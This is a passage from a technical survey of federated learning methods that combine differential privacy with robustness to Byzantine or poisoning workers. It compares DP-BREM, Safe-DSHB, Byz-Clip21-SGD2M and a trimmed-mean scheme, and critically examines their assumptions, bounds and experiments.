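A trusted server can inspect the exact vectors, combine them and add noise once. With 100 workers in the example above, the noise in the average then has length 10 instead of 100.

The rule that combines the vectors must have low sensitivity, which excludes many robust rules. Gu, Li and Xiong (2023) illustrate this in *DP-BREM* with the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. If one number changes by at most 1, the average changes by at most 0.2, but the median can change by 1. Adding more numbers lowers the sensitivity of the average but not that of the median.

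Their method, DP-BREM, therefore uses centred clipping, which averages clipped differences. A round works as follows:

1. Each worker clips every record's gradient to length R, averages the results and updates its momentum.
2. The server clips the difference between each worker's momentum and its own previous result to length C, and adds up the differences.
3. It adds Gaussian noise to the sum, divides by the number of workers and adds this to its previous result, which gives the direction of the next step.

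The limit R provides privacy, and the limit C provides robustness. One record can change a worker's momentum by at most R divided by the expected batch size. Clipping at C alone would guarantee only a bound of 2C, which is usually far larger.

Gu and colleagues compare the convergence bounds of three methods with f Byzantine workers. In the formulas, ρ measures the variation among honest gradients and σ measures the noise. The formulas omit constants and factors that all three methods share.

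| Where the noise enters | Bound proportional to | Value for d = 1,000,000, ρ = σ = 1, f = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | ρ√(1 + f) | 2.4 |
| Each worker's gradient | (ρ + σ√d)√(1 + f) | 2,450 |
| The server's sum | ρ√(1 + f + σ√d) | 32 |

Privacy noise multiplies the effect of the Byzantine workers if workers add it, but the two effects only add up if the server adds the noise after clipping.

The analysis assumes that honest workers' momentum vectors are independent draws from one distribution, so it does not cover hospitals with different kinds of patients. The privacy formula may also understate the privacy loss. It reduces the estimated loss because records are sampled at random, which assumes that a record affects a round only when it is in that round's batch, but momentum also carries information from earlier batches into later rounds.

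DP-BREM+ removes the need to trust the server with exact vectors. The workers jointly generate the noise, and cryptographic protocols reveal only the noisy sum. Gu and colleagues assume that the server may try to learn about the data but does not try to damage the model.

### What privacy alone does against poisoning

Differential privacy gives some protection against poisoned data even without a robust rule, because it limits how much any record can change the model. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, measure an attacker's failure by a cost that is never negative, such as the squared distance between the trained model and the model the attacker wants. If the expected cost is J without an attack and δ = 0, an attacker who changes k records cannot reduce it below

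e^(−kε) · J

At ε = 0.1, ten poisoned records cannot reduce the cost below 37% of J, and the attacker needs at least 24 to reduce it to a tenth of J. At ε = 2, two records may be enough for that. The protection weakens quickly as k grows. With 100 records and ε = 0.1, the bound is only 0.00005 · J. If δ is above zero, the theorem also requires an upper limit on the cost, and the bound reaches zero at some finite number of records.

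Ma and colleagues tested this by attacking two private learning methods. Their attack selects records to change, then adjusts their features or labels by gradient descent. It succeeded when it poisoned enough records, but it did less damage than the theorem permits. Private training may protect against poisoning better than the bound suggests, or stronger attacks may exist.

The theorem assumes that training follows the private procedure and that the attacker changes only data, so it does not cover a Byzantine worker who ignores the clipping and noise steps. If a trusted server clips every worker's whole update and adds enough noise to hide one worker, the same argument applies with k as the number of Byzantine workers. This requires much more noise than the small amount Sun and colleagues used to weaken a backdoor.

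### The price of having both

*On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) proves that privacy and robustness conflict when the server is honest but curious, meaning it follows the procedure but may try to learn about the workers' data. The paper also cites work in which privacy and robustness help each other when the server is trusted.

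In their setting, each of n workers holds m records, and everything an honest worker sends must be (ε, δ)-differentially private. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the final model's loss must then exceed the minimum by at least

d/(ε²nm²) + (f/n) · 1/(ε²m²) + (f/n) · G²

The term with d comes from privacy alone, and the term with G² comes from robustness alone when honest workers disagree. The middle term is added only when training is both private and robust.

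To prove the middle term, Allouah and colleagues give f workers records that all equal −1 and n − f − 1 workers records that all equal +1. The last worker holds private data. The server cannot identify the honest workers, so its answer must be close to the average of every group of n − f workers. A very accurate answer would therefore reveal the last worker's average more precisely than privacy allows.

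The proof uses a squared-distance loss and assumes very strong privacy. For 100 workers with 10,000 records each, ε must be below about 0.006. Allouah and colleagues say a different argument would remove this condition but give a slightly weaker bound. They also assume that a constant G limits the honest workers' disagreement at every model, so B = 0.

In their algorithm, Safe-DSHB, each worker clips the gradient of every record in a batch, averages the clipped gradients, adds noise and uses the result to update its momentum, which it sends to the server. The server combines the workers' momentum vectors with a robust rule. For strongly convex losses, the error matches the lower bound up to a factor of log(1/δ), provided that the rule stays accurate under high-dimensional noise.

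The proposed rule, SMEA, averages the subset of n − f vectors that has the smallest spread along the direction in which its vectors vary most. In the example with a million parameters, the total spread of 100 honest vectors is about one million, but their spread in any single direction is at most about 10,000. Because SMEA depends only on this directional spread, the extra error from combining privacy and robustness is about f/d times the error from privacy alone, which is negligible for large models. With a coordinate-wise or geometric median, the guarantee has an additional factor of d, so the extra error is f times the error from privacy alone.

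SMEA is impractical for large groups because the server has to examine every possible set of n − f workers. With ten Byzantine workers among 100, there are about 17 trillion such sets.

The analysis of Safe-DSHB also assumes that no record's gradient is longer than C, so clipping never changes a gradient and causes no bias. The gradients of a strongly convex loss grow without limit far from the minimum, so such a loss can satisfy this assumption only if the model stays within a bounded region. A second part of the theorem covers non-convex losses but still assumes bounded gradients.

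### Clipping differences before adding noise

Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions*, remove the bound on gradients with a method called Byz-Clip21-SGD2M. It builds on error feedback, which carries forward what clipping removes. In each round:

1. The server moves the model using its current combined vector.
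2. Worker i computes a noisy gradient gᵢ at the new model and updates its momentum, vᵢ ← (1 − a)·vᵢ + a·gᵢ.
3. The worker clips the difference between vᵢ and a running estimate uᵢ to length τ. It adds Gaussian noise to a copy of the clipped difference and sends the noisy copy to the server.
4. The worker adds b times the clipped difference, without noise, to uᵢ.
5. The server keeps its own estimate mᵢ for each worker and adds b times the received vector to it.
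6. The server combines the estimates m₁, …, mₙ with a robust rule.

The worker's momentum reduces the noise from random batches. The factor b acts as a second momentum step and limits the privacy noise that builds up in mᵢ. After T rounds, this noise is b√T times as large as the noise from one round. For 10,000 rounds, it is 100 times as large if b = 1 but no larger than one round's noise if b = 0.01. A smaller b also makes the estimates follow the gradients more slowly, because an honest worker's difference changes uᵢ by at most bτ per round.

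Clipping is used only for privacy here. A Byzantine worker can send a vector of any length and set its own mᵢ to any value, so protection against attacks comes entirely from the robust rule.

The theorem holds with high probability and for any (f, κ)-robust rule. With noise chosen for (ε, δ)-privacy, the average squared gradient is at most of order

Δ₀ · (R + R^(2/3)), where R = √(d/(n − f))/ε + √(κd)/ε + √κ

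apart from logarithmic factors and terms that vanish as training continues. The constant Δ₀ depends on the starting loss, the gradient noise and how far honest workers disagree at the starting model. The three terms of R are the costs of privacy, of combining privacy with robustness, and of robustness.

Islamov and colleagues call this bound essentially tight because it resembles the trilemma's lower bound. But the middle term of R grows with the number of parameters, unlike the lower bound's. The bound is also weak for large models. Since Δ₀ is at least half the squared gradient at the start, the bound guarantees no improvement when R is 1 or more. With 100 honest workers and ε = 8, R can be below 1 only if the model has fewer than 6,400 parameters. More records per worker would not help, because the privacy analysis does not use the random sampling of batches.

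The advantage of the theorem lies in its assumptions. All three methods in the table assume smooth losses.

| Method | Who adds noise | Other main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-DSHB | Each worker | No record's gradient is longer than C; honest workers' disagreement is bounded at every model |
| DP-BREM | A trusted server | Honest workers' momentum vectors are independent draws from one distribution |
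| Byz-Clip21-SGD2M | Each worker | Very large gradient noise is extremely rare (sub-Gaussian noise); the disagreement at the starting model enters Δ₀ |

Islamov and colleagues argue that DP-BREM's stated rate contradicts known lower bounds because it relies on an unrealistic assumption about momentum. In their comparison, they list Safe-DSHB as covering only strongly convex losses, but Safe-DSHB's theorem also covers non-convex losses.

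### Tests on handwritten digits

Islamov and colleagues trained two small networks on MNIST with 20 honest workers and a varying number of Byzantine ones. The attackers sent the honest average multiplied by −10, and the server used nearest-neighbour mixing followed by the coordinate-wise median. At values of ε from 3 to 23, Byz-Clip21-SGD2M matched or beat Safe-DSHB and a version of DP-SGD with the same robust rule. Under label-flipping, every method lost accuracy as the number of attackers grew, but Byz-Clip21-SGD2M usually did best.

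The comparison changed Safe-DSHB to clip each batch's gradient instead of each record's. Clipping after averaging gives a record much less protection for the same noise, so the change removes one of Safe-DSHB's main strengths. The privacy guarantees are also weak. At ε = 23, the guarantee allows one record to make an outcome almost ten billion times as likely. The δ of 0.0004 is about one divided by the number of images per worker, but it should be well below that.

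A second set of experiments clipped each record's gradient and used random sampling to reduce the noise, with ε between 0.1 and 3. No convergence theorem covers this version. At ε = 0.1, the older methods were slightly ahead in most comparisons. The new method was clearly better at ε = 0.3 and above with ten Byzantine workers and the simpler of the two networks. On CIFAR-10, the methods did not differ significantly.

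### A simulated network of banks and hospitals

In *Differentially Private Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Aggregation*, Nayak (2024) tested a simpler combination intended for fraud detection and clinical risk scoring. Each worker clips its whole update to length 3 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 per coordinate. The server then takes a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest 30% of values.

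Nayak generated 12,000 artificial examples instead of using bank or patient records. The examples had 24 features and two classes in a ratio of about 70 to 30, and the training data was divided unevenly among 20 workers. Five workers reversed their updates and doubled the length of those updates. The table gives averages over the last five of 60 rounds. The F1 score measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the model identifies the smaller class.

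| Method | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no attack | 84.1% | 0.722 |
| Plain average | 67.7% | 0.030 |
| Clipping and noise, then average | 66.3% | 0.024 |
| Trimmed mean without noise | 76.7% | 0.393 |
| Clipping and noise, then trimmed mean | 65.1% | 0.119 |

Nayak emphasises that the combined method's F1 score is four times the plain average's. But its accuracy is lower, and always predicting the larger class would be right about 70% of the time. Adding privacy to the trimmed mean cut its F1 score by more than two-thirds.

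The privacy guarantee is also much weaker than stated. Nayak calculates ε as if each round sampled one worker in 20, which gives ε ≈ 9.3 for these settings. But all 20 workers take part in every round of the algorithm, and the same formula then gives ε of about 186, which offers practically no protection. In another test with more noise, the trimmed mean's advantage over private averaging narrowed once the stated ε fell below about 10. Nayak attributes this to noise changing the order of the values that the trimmed mean sorts.
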